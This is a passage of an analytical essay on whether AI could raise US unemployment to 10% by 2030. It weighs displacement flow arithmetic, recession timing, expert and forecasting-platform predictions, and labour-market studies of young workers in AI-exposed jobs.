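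To hold unemployment at 10% through displacement alone, with the job-finding rate still at 28%, AI would have to displace about 2.9 million more people every month, or more than 170 million in five years. That exceeds the whole labour force, so many people would have to lose several jobs each. They would also have to find new jobs at a rate that looks impossible, since all US employers made only 5.4 million hires in September.

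So a steady stream of job losses can't produce the unemployment Amodei forecast if displaced workers soon find other jobs. Unemployment rises more if the losses come in a burst. The table gives the peak rise in unemployment when AI displaces 10 million people over different periods.

| Period | Rise if 28% find work each month | Rise if 10% find work each month |
|---|---|---|
| Five years | 0.35 points | 1.0 point |
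| One year | 1.7 points | 3.5 points |
| One month | 5.9 points | 5.9 points |

Even the one-month burst of job losses, which is hardly realistic, would fade quickly at the usual job-finding rate, adding only 0.8 percentage points to the unemployment rate after six months. But the job-finding rate would fall if 10 million extra people were applying for the same vacancies.

### How AI could slow the search for work

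AI can also lower the job-finding rate directly, because a firm that needs fewer people can stop replacing those who leave. In the model by Korinek and colleagues, employers do this first and lay off workers only if it doesn't cut enough jobs. About 0.63% of workers in the model's cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) leave each month in normal times, so these occupations could shrink by about 7% a year without layoffs. In the extreme scenario, they shrink by 21.5% between mid-2026 and the start of 2030. That also averages about 7% a year, but most of the decline comes after 2027.

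A hiring freeze doesn't put people out of work, but it removes openings that unemployed people would have filled, so the separation rate *s* stays low while the job-finding rate *f* falls. In the extreme scenario, unemployment among cognitive workers rises from 2.9% to 17.9%, partly because they struggle to move into other kinds of work. The model assumes that their search outside cognitive jobs is only 4% as effective as their search within them, compared with 17% in normal times. AI has not yet displaced enough people for anyone to measure the lower figure.

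*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026), a simulation in which AI systems compete with people for vacancies, reaches a similar result. When AI costs about as much as a human worker, dismissals stop and all the displacement happens through hiring. Unemployment then rises by 7.2 percentage points if customers buy little more as prices fall, and hardly at all if they buy a lot more.

The rise in unemployment also depends on which jobs people can realistically move into. *Automation and occupational mobility* (del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues, 2019) applied Frey and Osborne's automation scores to a network of 464 US occupations, built from records of people's job changes. In the model, unemployment stayed well above normal for about a decade. It was roughly 25% higher than it would have been if people could move freely between occupations, because some groups of workers competed for very few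 vacancies while jobs elsewhere went unfilled. Dispatchers and pharmacy aides had the same automation score, 0.72, but long-term unemployment rose by 19% among dispatchers and fell by about as much among pharmacy aides. The automation scenario is out of date, but limits on moving between occupations should matter for AI too.

Job losses can also spread to people whose work AI can't do. Displaced workers spend less, so restaurants and builders lose customers and cut staff, which raises *s* and lowers *f* for everyone. The 11.9% unemployment rate in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario doesn't include this effect. Investment in data centres and spending by people whom AI makes richer would have the opposite effect, which could easily be larger at first.

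The US job-finding rate has been falling, but workers in the jobs most exposed to AI account for at most about a third of the decline, according to the Richmond Fed.

### Job losses that the rate leaves out

People can leave unemployment without finding a job. In October, 1.6 million unemployed Americans, or 22% of the previous month's total, stopped looking for work. Another 4.9 million people went straight from a job to being outside the labour force, three times as many as went from a job to unemployment. Most left for ordinary reasons, such as retirement, study or caring for a child, and 5.0 million people moved the other way, from outside the labour force into a job. But a displaced worker who retires early at 61 is also counted as leaving the labour force, not as unemployed.

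If 10% of displaced workers find a job each month and another 22% stop looking, 32% leave unemployment each month. Ten million displacements over five years would then add only 0.3 percentage points to the unemployment rate, slightly less than in the example where everyone quickly finds work. But nearly 7 million of those workers would have left the labour force, at least for a time. The likely number is lower, because many people who stop looking soon start again, and people with long careers behind them probably give up less readily than the average job-seeker.

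Faster displacement may also push a larger share of displaced workers out of the labour force for good. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models two economies in which AI eventually automates the same amount of work. Adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level in one economy and 4.4 years in the other. Retraining places are limited, so the queue for them grows in the faster economy. Those who do retrain also enter their new occupations at about the same time, which pushes down wages there. Waiting to retrain becomes less worthwhile, so more people choose early retirement or disability benefits. The share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good is 8% in the slower economy and 26% in the faster one.

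The 8% comes from data on displaced workers, while the 26% depends on how much retraining capacity is assumed in the model. Governments and firms could add capacity, but it would take time. If the 26% were right and AI displaced 10 million people, 2.6 million would leave the labour force permanently. That would lower the participation rate, which Money Tracker Daily gives as 61.8% for November, by about one percentage point. Spread over five years, the departures would average about 500,000 people a year, half the decline in the labour force that Rainey reported for the past year. A decline of that size would be easy to mistake for the effect of ageing or lower immigration.

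Korinek and colleagues assume in their model that everyone who loses a job keeps looking for work. If some people gave up, the same job losses would produce an unemployment rate below 11.9%. A fast shock would thus push the official rate up, because more people would be looking for work at the same time, but also down, because more would stop looking.

### Why layoffs may wait for a recession

Goldman found that routine jobs disappeared mostly in recessions, which matters for judging the chance of a burst of job losses. Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025) estimated that each point of productivity growth from technology usually raises unemployment by 0.3 points, an effect that fades within two years. Lichtenberg reported that Briggs also found an extra rise of 0.1 to 0.2 points when unemployment was already rising. Job losses cluster in downturns because firms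 put off reorganising while business is good and cut their least productive work when they need to save money.

Job advertisements provide better evidence for this. Hershbein and Kahn (2018), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, compared US metropolitan areas that the 2008 recession hit hard with areas it hit less. Employers in the hard-hit areas raised their skill requirements more and kept them higher until at least the end of 2015. They also invested more in equipment. The change was strongest in routine office jobs. All these areas had access to the same technology, so the depth of the local recession plausibly explains the difference. Hershbein and Kahn add, in a passage quoted in the Upjohn Institute's *Do recessions accelerate the adoption of technology and offshoring?*, that adjusting is harder when many people's skills lose value at the same time.

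The pattern is much weaker outside the United States. *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?* (Graetz and Michaels, 2016) covers 71 recessions in 17 rich countries between 1970 and 2011. In the United States, employment grew by just over 5% in the two years after a typical recession before 1990, and by just under 1% after later ones. In the other countries, output recovered more slowly after 1985, but employment did not recover significantly more slowly. Those countries had also adopted computers, so their employment recoveries should have weakened too if computers were the cause. Industries with a lot of routine work shed more labour in recessions, but they had done so before 1985 as well, so computers may have had little to do with their losses.

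This is a serious objection to treating the pattern as a general law of automation, but a weaker one to using it for a US forecast, since Graetz and Michaels found the pattern in the American data too. That may be because American firms find it easier to lay people off. Still, Goldman's chart of routine jobs covers only a few recessions, one of which was caused by the pandemic.

AI layoffs would raise unemployment much more if they were concentrated in a recession. Suppose the separation rate rises to 1.5% and the job-finding rate falls to 18%. Unemployment would then rise from 4.1% to 7.4% in a year. If firms also replaced 5 million people with AI during that year, it would reach 8.6%. The AI layoffs would add 1.2 points, whereas the same 5 million spread over five good years would add less than 0.2. If the extra applicants then reduced the job-finding rate to 15% for everyone, unemployment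 would be 9.8%. This is a more believable route to 10% than steady displacement, but the recession would account for more than half of the rise.

### Goldman's delayed wave

In November 2026, Goldman applied this argument to the wave of AI layoffs that people had feared at the start of the year but that had not happened. Its economists wrote that layoffs had stayed at about 1% of jobs a month. Lichtenberg reported that new claims for unemployment benefit averaged 195,000 a week over four weeks, the lowest on record. Goldman expects this "low-hire, low-fire" labour market to last one more year and AI displacement to have a larger impact after that.

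Sceptics think large job losses from AI may not happen at all. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that as AI does more of the core task, people spend more time checking and supervising it. The political writer Richard Hanania wrote of Amodei's forecast, "You have to try really hard to see any progression toward that point." He thinks managers keep staff for reasons that have little to do with output, such as liking to have people to boss around, wanting someone to share the blame when things go wrong and not wanting to feel bad about cutting jobs.

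Narayanan's objection is stronger, because if checking AI's work takes up the time that AI saves, firms have no spare workers to cut, even in a recession. The objection will weaken if AI becomes reliable enough to need less checking. Hanania's reasons explain why firms keep people they could do without while profits are good, but not why they would keep them when money runs short. A recession also gives reluctant managers an excuse to lay people off. On this point, Hanania's argument fits Goldman's quite well.

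Goldman's view has its own weakness, because low layoffs can't count as evidence against it until a recession arrives. A recession would test its prediction that jobs AI can do should shrink by more than they did in similar past recessions. Goldman's timing is harder to justify. It doesn't forecast a recession in 2027, so its history of recessions can't explain why the effect should grow from 2028.

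### Why the timing is so hard to forecast

If most AI layoffs happen only in a downturn, predicting when unemployment will jump requires predicting the next recession, which professional forecasters have rarely managed a year ahead. In August, the SPF panel gave nearly the same odds of a slump for each of the next four quarters, so its forecasts don't indicate when one is most likely. Someone who knew exactly how many jobs AI will eventually displace could still be wrong by years about when unemployment will rise.

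Firms' expectations of one another also make unemployment harder to forecast. In the theoretical model in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, AI leads some firms to create jobs and others to destroy them, and the two groups fail to coordinate. The same technology can then lead to more than one long-run outcome, and unemployment may rise and fall along the way. If the model is right, even complete knowledge of what AI can do might not be enough to predict which path the economy will take.

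The current unemployment rate doesn't help much either, because it responds quickly to the latest flows into and out of unemployment. If firms have found they could do without a tenth of their staff but have not yet cut those jobs, November's 4.0% rate does not show it. That rate is equally consistent with Narayanan's view that firms have not found this.

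## What expert panels and forecasting platforms predict, and how their earlier AI forecasts fared

The SPF median doesn't show whether panel members doubt that AI will become much more capable or think the economy will cope if it does. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked about these two questions separately in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The superforecasters had verified records of unusually accurate forecasts, and most had finished in the top 2% of a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour.

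Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030 and gave the probability that each would be the most accurate. A capability counted only if AI could do the task about as cheaply and reliably as a professional, but AI didn't have to be in actual use for that task.

| Scenario | What AI can do by the end of 2030 | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
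|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | About half of one-day freelance software jobs; unloads dishwashers in some homes | 39% | 38% | 45% | 41% |
| Moderate | Nearly all five-day freelance software jobs; drives anywhere a person can | 47% | 46% | 42% | 41% |
| Rapid | Outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and bookkeeper; does housework in any home | 14% | 16% | 13% | 18% |

The economists thus gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress. They also forecast the economy under each scenario and all things considered.

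| Economists' median forecast | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 | Unemployment, 2030 | Unemployment, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 61.5% | 59.2% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Moderate progress | 60.7% | 57.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Rapid progress | 59.3% | 55.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| All things considered | 61.0% | 58.3% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The study's main labour measure is the participation rate, which moves less with the business cycle than unemployment does. The rate fell from 62.6% in January 2025 to about 61.8% in November 2026, which is half the fall that economists expected by 2030. AI may have little to do with this, since economists expected an ageing population to lower participation anyway.

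Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million lost jobs in 2050 to AI if progress is rapid. They multiply the gap between the slow and rapid forecasts, 4.2 percentage points, by today's 270 million adults, which gives about 11 million, and round down to 10 million. "Lost jobs" is a loose term here because the figure counts people who are neither working nor looking for work, some of whom might have stopped working because AI had made them rich enough to do so.

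### What they expect for unemployment

The study's secondary question, on the unemployment rate, is a much closer test of Amodei's claim about unemployment than the participation forecast, which can't confirm or contradict it. The table gives each group's median forecast for the beginning of 2030, with the typical respondent's 80% range in brackets. The typical respondent saw a one-in-ten chance that the rate would be above that range.

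| Group | All things considered | Under rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 5.0% (3.0–7.8%) | 6.0% (3.5–9.9%) |
| AI experts | 4.8% (3.1–8.3%) | 7.0% (3.9–10.8%) |
| Superforecasters | 4.6% (3.5–8.7%) | 6.0% (3.5–11.0%) |
| Public | 4.3% (3.1–6.5%) | 5.4% (3.5–8.7%) |

The typical economist therefore gave 10% unemployment less than a one-in-ten chance, rising to about one in ten if AI could outdo people at most kinds of work. Economists' median forecast is one percentage point above today's rate, but they don't seem to attribute the increase to AI, because they also expect 5.0% under slow progress. AI experts expect a larger effect, with unemployment at 4.6% under slow progress and 7.0% under rapid progress. A quarter of them put the top of their all-things-considered range at 10.5% or more, which is within Amodei's range.

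The question covers only the beginning of 2030, so a spike in 2028 that had faded by then would not count. Neither would one that began in spring 2030, just before Amodei's deadline.

The unemployment rate also leaves out part of the job loss that economists expect under rapid progress. They expect labour force participation to be 2.2 points lower in that scenario than under slow progress. If those people had stayed in the labour force and looked for work, unemployment would be about 9.4% instead of 6%. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate questions, but it suggests that the economists' rapid scenario is worse than its unemployment rate indicates, and not far below the bottom of Amodei's range.

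### Why they expect capable AI to change so little

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study for general readers, lists slow and uneven adoption first among the economists' reasons. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned shortages of chips and energy, trade wars, and falling immigration.

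The typical economist expects generative AI to assist with about 10% of US working hours at the beginning of 2030, up from roughly 3% in 2024. If progress is rapid enough that AI could outperform every freelance programmer and paralegal, the forecast rises to 24%, which still leaves people doing about three-quarters of their work without it. Mass unemployment by 2030 is very unlikely if these forecasts are right, but much faster adoption would undercut most of the basis for the economists' unemployment forecasts.

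The sample is also weaker than its size suggests. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 (3%) completed the survey. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group of well-known economists the researchers had tried to recruit. The researchers acknowledge that the charts of past data beside the questions may have kept forecasts too close to past trends.

In February 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys a larger group of experts, asked its members a shorter version of the main study's questions. The median economist on the panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main study, and the median AI expert gave it 23%, compared with 15%. Karger and colleagues suggest that experts may have been coming to expect faster progress. But the difference may have more to do with who took part, because a similar panel of 361 experts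 had already given the rapid scenario a 22% chance on average in June 2025.

The LEAP economists' forecasts for the economy were nonetheless almost the same as those in the main study. They expected participation of 61.4% in 2030, compared with 61.0% in the main study. Computer scientists, whom the main study didn't include as a group, were gloomier about the rapid scenario, in which they expected participation to fall to 57.4% by 2030 and 50% by 2050. The shorter version left out unemployment.

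### Whether they disagree about AI or about the economy

The economist Tom Cunningham has argued that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance, a measure of spread, of all the economists' forecasts. They fitted a curve to each economist's range and pooled the curves. They then used a standard identity:

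Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S])

*Y* is the outcome, such as unemployment in 2030, and *S* is the scenario, either rapid or not. The first term is the average spread of outcomes within a scenario, and the second is the spread of expected outcomes between scenarios. Each term splits further into the uncertainty that individual economists express and the disagreement between them.

| Source of the spread | Unemployment, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
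|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome, given the scenario | 81.0% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome, given the scenario | 15.3% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about the scenario | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about the scenario | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Disagreement about AI's effects therefore accounts for far more of the spread than disagreement about its pace does. Most of the spread in the unemployment forecasts, though, comes from each economist being very unsure, rather than from disagreement among them.

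Economists disagree about how fast AI will progress. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But the typical economist expects unemployment to be one percentage point higher under rapid progress, so raising its probability from 6.7% to 20% adds 0.13 points to the expected rate. For someone who thinks rapid progress would bring 20% unemployment, the same change would add about 2 points. The 0.13-point effect therefore reflects what these economists believe and doesn't show that the pace of AI is unimportant.

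The second row may also include some disagreement about pace. Two people who both assume rapid progress can still imagine different technology, for instance if one expects capable robots and the other only capable software. Karger and colleagues think this matters little, because respondents' written explanations suggest that they read the scenarios similarly.

### Metaculus, markets and imagined futures

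Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts and receive a score for accuracy. In early December 2026, the median forecasts on its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, a set of questions on AI and jobs, were that, compared with 2025, total US employment would be 1% higher in 2027, 0.5% lower in 2030 and 4% lower in 2035. These medians give more weight to recent forecasts. Five of the contributors are "Pro Forecasters", whom the site chose for their past accuracy and who have to explain their reasoning.

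These forecasts are about employment, so they don't translate directly into unemployment either. If the labour force stayed the same size, a 0.5% fall in employment would add about half a point to the unemployment rate, and a 4% fall nearly four points. The labour force is shrinking, so the effect would probably be smaller. Metaculus forecasters are more worried about the 2030s than about the years before Amodei's deadline. They expect the unemployment rate of new graduates to nearly double between 2025 and 2035, and one Pro Forecaster predicts "mass unemployment" by 2035, compared with the usual rate of about 4%.

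The employment questions don't cover what causes the change. Metaculus attributes most of the change to AI because the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment to grow by about 3% over the decade despite an ageing population. This comparison is weak because the Bureau assumes full employment in the final year and already allows for some effects of AI. As a better test, Metaculus has also asked what would happen to employment if AI stopped improving, but it has not yet published the results.

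Forecasters on Metaculus don't stake money, but traders on prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket buy shares that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, so the price gives a rough probability. A market on whether unemployment will reach 10% by May 2030 would have clear terms, but its price could easily be too high. Suppose a share that pays $1 if unemployment reaches 10% costs 5 cents, and a trader is sure that it won't. Betting against it means paying 95 cents now to receive $1 in three and a half years, a return of about 1.5% a year. Unless the exchange pays interest on the money, a savings account may be a better deal, so few people would bother to correct the price. A public bet between two people avoids this problem if they pay only at the end, but the odds they accept may be far from anyone else's.

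Readers can easily mistake scenarios for forecasts. In February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published a memo written as if in June 2028, after AI had pushed US unemployment above 10% and share prices had collapsed. Citrini presented it as a scenario, not a prediction. The memo can show how job losses might spread to consumer spending and then to financial markets, but it gives no probabilities, so nobody can score its accuracy. Added detail makes a scenario more persuasive but less likely to happen as written. If a scenario depends on five steps, and each has a 70% chance once the previous ones have happened, the full sequence has a 17% chance. Karger and colleagues also used imagined scenarios, but their respondents assigned probabilities to them, so researchers can check them after 2030.

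### How earlier forecasts of AI progress fared

Superforecasters and forecasting websites do well on ordinary questions. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives Brier scores of 0.146 for superforecasters' combined forecasts and 0.195 for regular forecasters' combined forecasts, both better than the 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. But tournament questions tend to be clear-cut, and superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on events a year or less away.

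*Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports that Metaculus forecasters also scored 0.146 in a tournament on AI that ran from December 2018 to December 2019. That is a good score, but many of the 100 questions were still open, and questions that resolve early may well be easier than those that take years.

Forecasters' record on the speed of AI progress is much worse. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid forecasters to predict how well AI would do on sets of test questions. They expected the best system to solve about 13% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, by June 2022. It solved about 50%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the results fell in the "far right tail" of the forecasts, meaning that the forecasters had thought such high scores very unlikely. They underestimated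 progress again in a follow-up contest for 2023.

Reviewers disagree about who did worst. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that AI experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that superforecasters missed by the widest margin, Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd did best, and machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year. The second account is more detailed and better fits the results of a larger tournament.

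In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 170 people, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on particular risks, answered 59 questions. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that they debated in groups and typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. One question was when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The median superforecaster said 2035 and the median expert 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by the end of 2025, and experts 8.6%. Those forecasts have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible score of 1.

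A single miss on an event given a 2.3% chance would be weak evidence of poor forecasting, but these forecasters underestimated AI progress on several tests and in more than one year. They probably relied on past rates of progress, which works for most subjects but fails when progress speeds up. In the 2025–26 survey, superforecasters gave rapid progress the lowest probability of any group and slow progress the highest. They may be right this time, but their record on AI progress is among the worst of any group, even though their general forecasting record is the best.

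### How quickly the surveys went out of date

AI agents have become much better at freelance projects since the survey. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on such projects, in October 2025, the same month Karger and colleagues began collecting answers. The best agent's success rate on the index rose from 2.5% then to 41.3% by November 2026. Anthropic put two slightly older models, its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about 21%.

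The success rate rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months and roughly doubled from one generation of models to the next. It can't keep doubling, because it can't exceed 100%. But the economists gave a 39% chance to the slow scenario, in which AI handles about half of one-day freelance software jobs at the end of 2030. The index covers several kinds of freelance work, so the two success rates aren't directly comparable. Still, reaching 41.3% across those kinds of work four years early makes the slow scenario look nearly obsolete for work done on a computer.

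The slow scenario is less obviously outdated on robots, which the scenarios also cover. Judges in 2030 could still choose "slow" if AI wrote excellent software but couldn't reliably load a dishwasher in an unfamiliar kitchen. Even so, anyone answering the survey today would have good reason to give the slow scenario less than 39%.

The index measures what AI can do, but employers may use only part of that capability. When an agent succeeds on 41.3% of projects, someone has to check its work to find the failures. Narayanan expects this checking to keep people busy. It becomes a smaller obstacle to using agents as their success rate rises, so the effect on jobs could be slight for a long time and then grow quickly.

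### Forecasts of deployment that came too early

By contrast, forecasts of when people would use a technology have often been too early. In 2016 John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would carry most of Lyft's passengers within five years, and that private car ownership would all but end in major US cities by 2025. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Neither prediction came close, although the technology worked in some places. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Expanding it took years, because a car has to handle rare situations safely, each new city needs preparation, and regulators can stop a service after an accident. Hinton's forecast about radiologists failed in a similar way. AI became able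 to read scans, but hospitals kept hiring radiologists.

Zimmer and Musk were selling something and nobody was scoring their predictions, so it isn't fair to compare them with the tournament forecasters. Superforecasters might have done better on self-driving cars. But the two men's predictions are relevant to Amodei's forecast, because his position is closer to that of an executive predicting rapid adoption of his own product than to that of an economist filling in a survey.

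Cars may also be a poor guide to office work. A mistake on the road can kill someone, while a colleague can often correct a mistake in a draft contract before it does any harm. Firms can also start using new software without buying vehicles or waiting for a licence. Adoption should therefore be faster, at least where mistakes do little harm. Even so, Metaculus puts the share of American workers who used AI every day at only 15% in May 2026, though forecasters there note that some people may not realise their ordinary software includes AI. Even when an occupation shrinks very fast, the decline can come well after the technology that causes it. One of the site's forecasters points out that jobs processing photographs fell by half between 2010 and 2015, though digital cameras had already made the work almost obsolete.

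### What each error means for job losses

Forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI's capabilities would improve, while enthusiasts have overestimated how quickly people would adopt it. These errors don't cancel out, because they affect different parts of a forecast.

A panel could be badly wrong about AI progress and still have a reasonable central forecast for unemployment, while greatly understating the risk of very high unemployment. Suppose economists have underestimated AI again, and the true chance of rapid progress is 50% instead of 14%. They forecast unemployment about one percentage point higher under rapid progress, so the expected rate would rise by less than 0.4 points. But they also gave unemployment of 10% or more about a one-in-ten chance under rapid progress, so that scenario's contribution to the overall probability of such high unemployment would rise from about 1.4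 to 5 percentage points.

An error about how quickly firms adopt AI mostly changes when unemployment rises. If AI becomes capable enough by 2028 but firms take ten years to reorganise around it, Amodei could be right about the technology and wrong about unemployment by May 2030, much as Zimmer was right that driverless taxis would exist but wrong about the timing. Slow adoption would also give people more time to change jobs, so unemployment would probably peak lower as well as later.

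The economists disagree most about what happens to employment once AI can do most work and firms are free to use it, and neither record tests predictions about this. Economists expect about 6% unemployment in that case, and AI experts expect 7%. The Olympiad result shows that such groups can be wrong about the pace of AI, but no comparable event has yet shown whether they are right about its effect on jobs.

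## What labour-market data show so far

Researchers now have four years of data from the period in which firms began to use AI chatbots. Most of them date its start to November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and make the same comparison. They sort occupations by AI exposure and subtract the change in less exposed jobs from the change in exposed ones:

effect = (exposed jobs after − before) − (less exposed jobs after − before)

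The subtraction removes anything that affects both groups equally, such as a general slowdown. The remaining difference measures AI's effect only if the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, and there are good reasons to doubt that. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) lists several changes in 2022 that fell mainly on exposed office jobs. In March the Federal Reserve began its steepest interest-rate rises in four decades. Tech firms were ending a pandemic hiring boom, and job advertisements for software developers peaked early in the year. A tax change made US firms spread the deduction of developers' pay over five years. Many employers were also reorganising around remote work.

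### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

The most prominent evidence of harm comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for more than 26 million US workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of ADP's client firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees, from January 2021 to June 2026, and divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment has fallen by about 11% since November 2022 in the two most exposed groups and grown by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap.

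The first version of the paper, in August 2025, reported a fall of 13%. That figure came from a regression that adjusted for each firm's overall hiring, but the 19% is unadjusted, so comparing the two exaggerates the change. Without the adjustment, the shortfall grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% eleven months later. The adjusted estimates have also become less dependable. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report that these estimates depended more on modelling choices after they improved their data.

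The employment gap between young workers in AI-exposed jobs and other young workers comes from hiring. Since 2022, young workers in exposed jobs have become less likely to leave their employer, by at least as much as other young workers, so a wave of dismissals can't be the cause. Base pay has barely moved. Total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4%, against 6% for the whole sample, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that AI has not caused widespread job losses.

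Some details do point towards AI. The losses are largest in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Anthropic's Claude, and they don't appear where people mostly use it to help with work they do themselves. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations changes little. The decline among young workers in the most exposed jobs is also steepest, at about 19%, in the states that use Claude most for the size of their workforce. (Those states may differ in other ways, and the regional figures show the steepest declines in the West and Northeast.)

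In a sample of firms that goes back to 2018, young workers' employment fell by 18% in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation who have a degree halves this fall to 9%, which is only just distinguishable from chance. The adjustment may account for something other than AI that hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. It may also remove part of AI's own effect, because AI is best at the kind of written-down knowledge that universities teach. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as the ends of a range. They also find a gap in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, which an explanation based only on graduates would not predict.

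Employment in the most and least exposed jobs did not move in parallel even before ChatGPT. Exposed jobs did unusually well in the pandemic, when people could do them from home. Among young workers, employment in the most exposed jobs rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The fall had erased that 13-point gain by November 2022, so the end of the pandemic boom can't by itself explain why the decline continued for more than three years afterwards. But whatever else was reducing employment in exposed jobs in 2022 may have continued to do so.

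The biggest doubt is whether ADP's clients represent the country. They are larger than the average firm and employ more people in exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their result against the Census Bureau's large American Community Survey for 2022 to 2024. The gap for young workers was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 in the survey, which could be chance. Part of the difference may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weights respondents, since the unweighted survey gap is about 5 points. In professional, information and financial services, the two gaps are similar, at 23 and 21 points. The results differ most in education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs grew faster in the survey. The decline in white-collar industries looks real, but the 19% figure probably overstates the decline for the economy as a whole.

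### Whether employers that use AI cut more jobs

Employers in exposed occupations may not use AI, so if AI is replacing young workers, the losses should be larger at firms that have adopted it. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) tests this in Denmark, where hiring and firing are about as easy as in the United States. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, covering 11 exposed occupations such as software development, accounting and customer support. They linked the answers to government records of every employee's pay, hours and occupation.

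The decline in early-career employment appears in Denmark too. Between October 2022 and December 2024 young workers' share of employment in the exposed occupations fell by about 0.6 percentage points, from a starting level of around 8%. But workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots, about 43% of the total, reduced their share of young workers no more than the others did. The estimate is precise enough to rule out an extra fall of more than a third of a point. At that limit, adoption would explain

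0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 points

of the 0.6-point decline, or less than a quarter. Hours and earnings didn't change measurably either. The workers' own answers suggest why, since 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks.

This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the early decline, because it compares firms that use the technology with firms that don't. It is less informative about 2026, because the data end in December 2024, before AI agents could do much work on their own, and adoption was still fairly light. Even at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, paid for a company chatbot and offered training, only 28% of workers used one every day.

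The comparison would also miss an effect that reached adopters and non-adopters alike. A firm might stop hiring juniors because its managers expect AI to do the work soon, whether or not the firm has adopted it. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such hiring freezes as one possible cause of the decline. An experiment that Frank and colleagues describe gives some reason to doubt this explanation. Employers who saw evidence of what AI can do raised their estimates of how much white-collar work it could automate but did not change their hiring plans to match.

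American evidence on adoption is less reassuring. Frank and colleagues cite a study that compared US firms advertising specialist generative-AI jobs with firms that did not, and found that junior employment fell from 2023 at the firms advertising those jobs. The two results could both be right, because a firm that recruits AI specialists has adopted AI much more extensively than one that lets its staff use a chatbot. But the firms recruiting specialists may also have been restructuring for other reasons, and junior employment across the firms in the study had stopped growing in mid-2022.

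### A decline that began before ChatGPT

Frank and colleagues (January 2026, revised October) dispute the starting date that most of these studies use. They used monthly unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025 to calculate how likely workers in each state and broad occupational group were to be claiming benefits. People in exposed occupations normally have a much lower risk than people in jobs such as construction. That gap began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, and in some quarters since 2023 it has disappeared. In the most exposed occupations, the risk levelled off after the release, when it should have kept rising if AI were the cause.

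In Frank and colleagues' model, interest rates account for most of the change. Once they allowed exposed occupations to respond differently to rates, exposure after ChatGPT explained almost nothing more. When they left rates out, the same data showed a large "effect" of ChatGPT. This is a warning that any study beginning in November 2022 may mistake the effect of rates for that of AI. It is weaker evidence that AI had no effect, because rates were high during most of the months in which firms were adopting AI, and one such period is not enough to separate the two.

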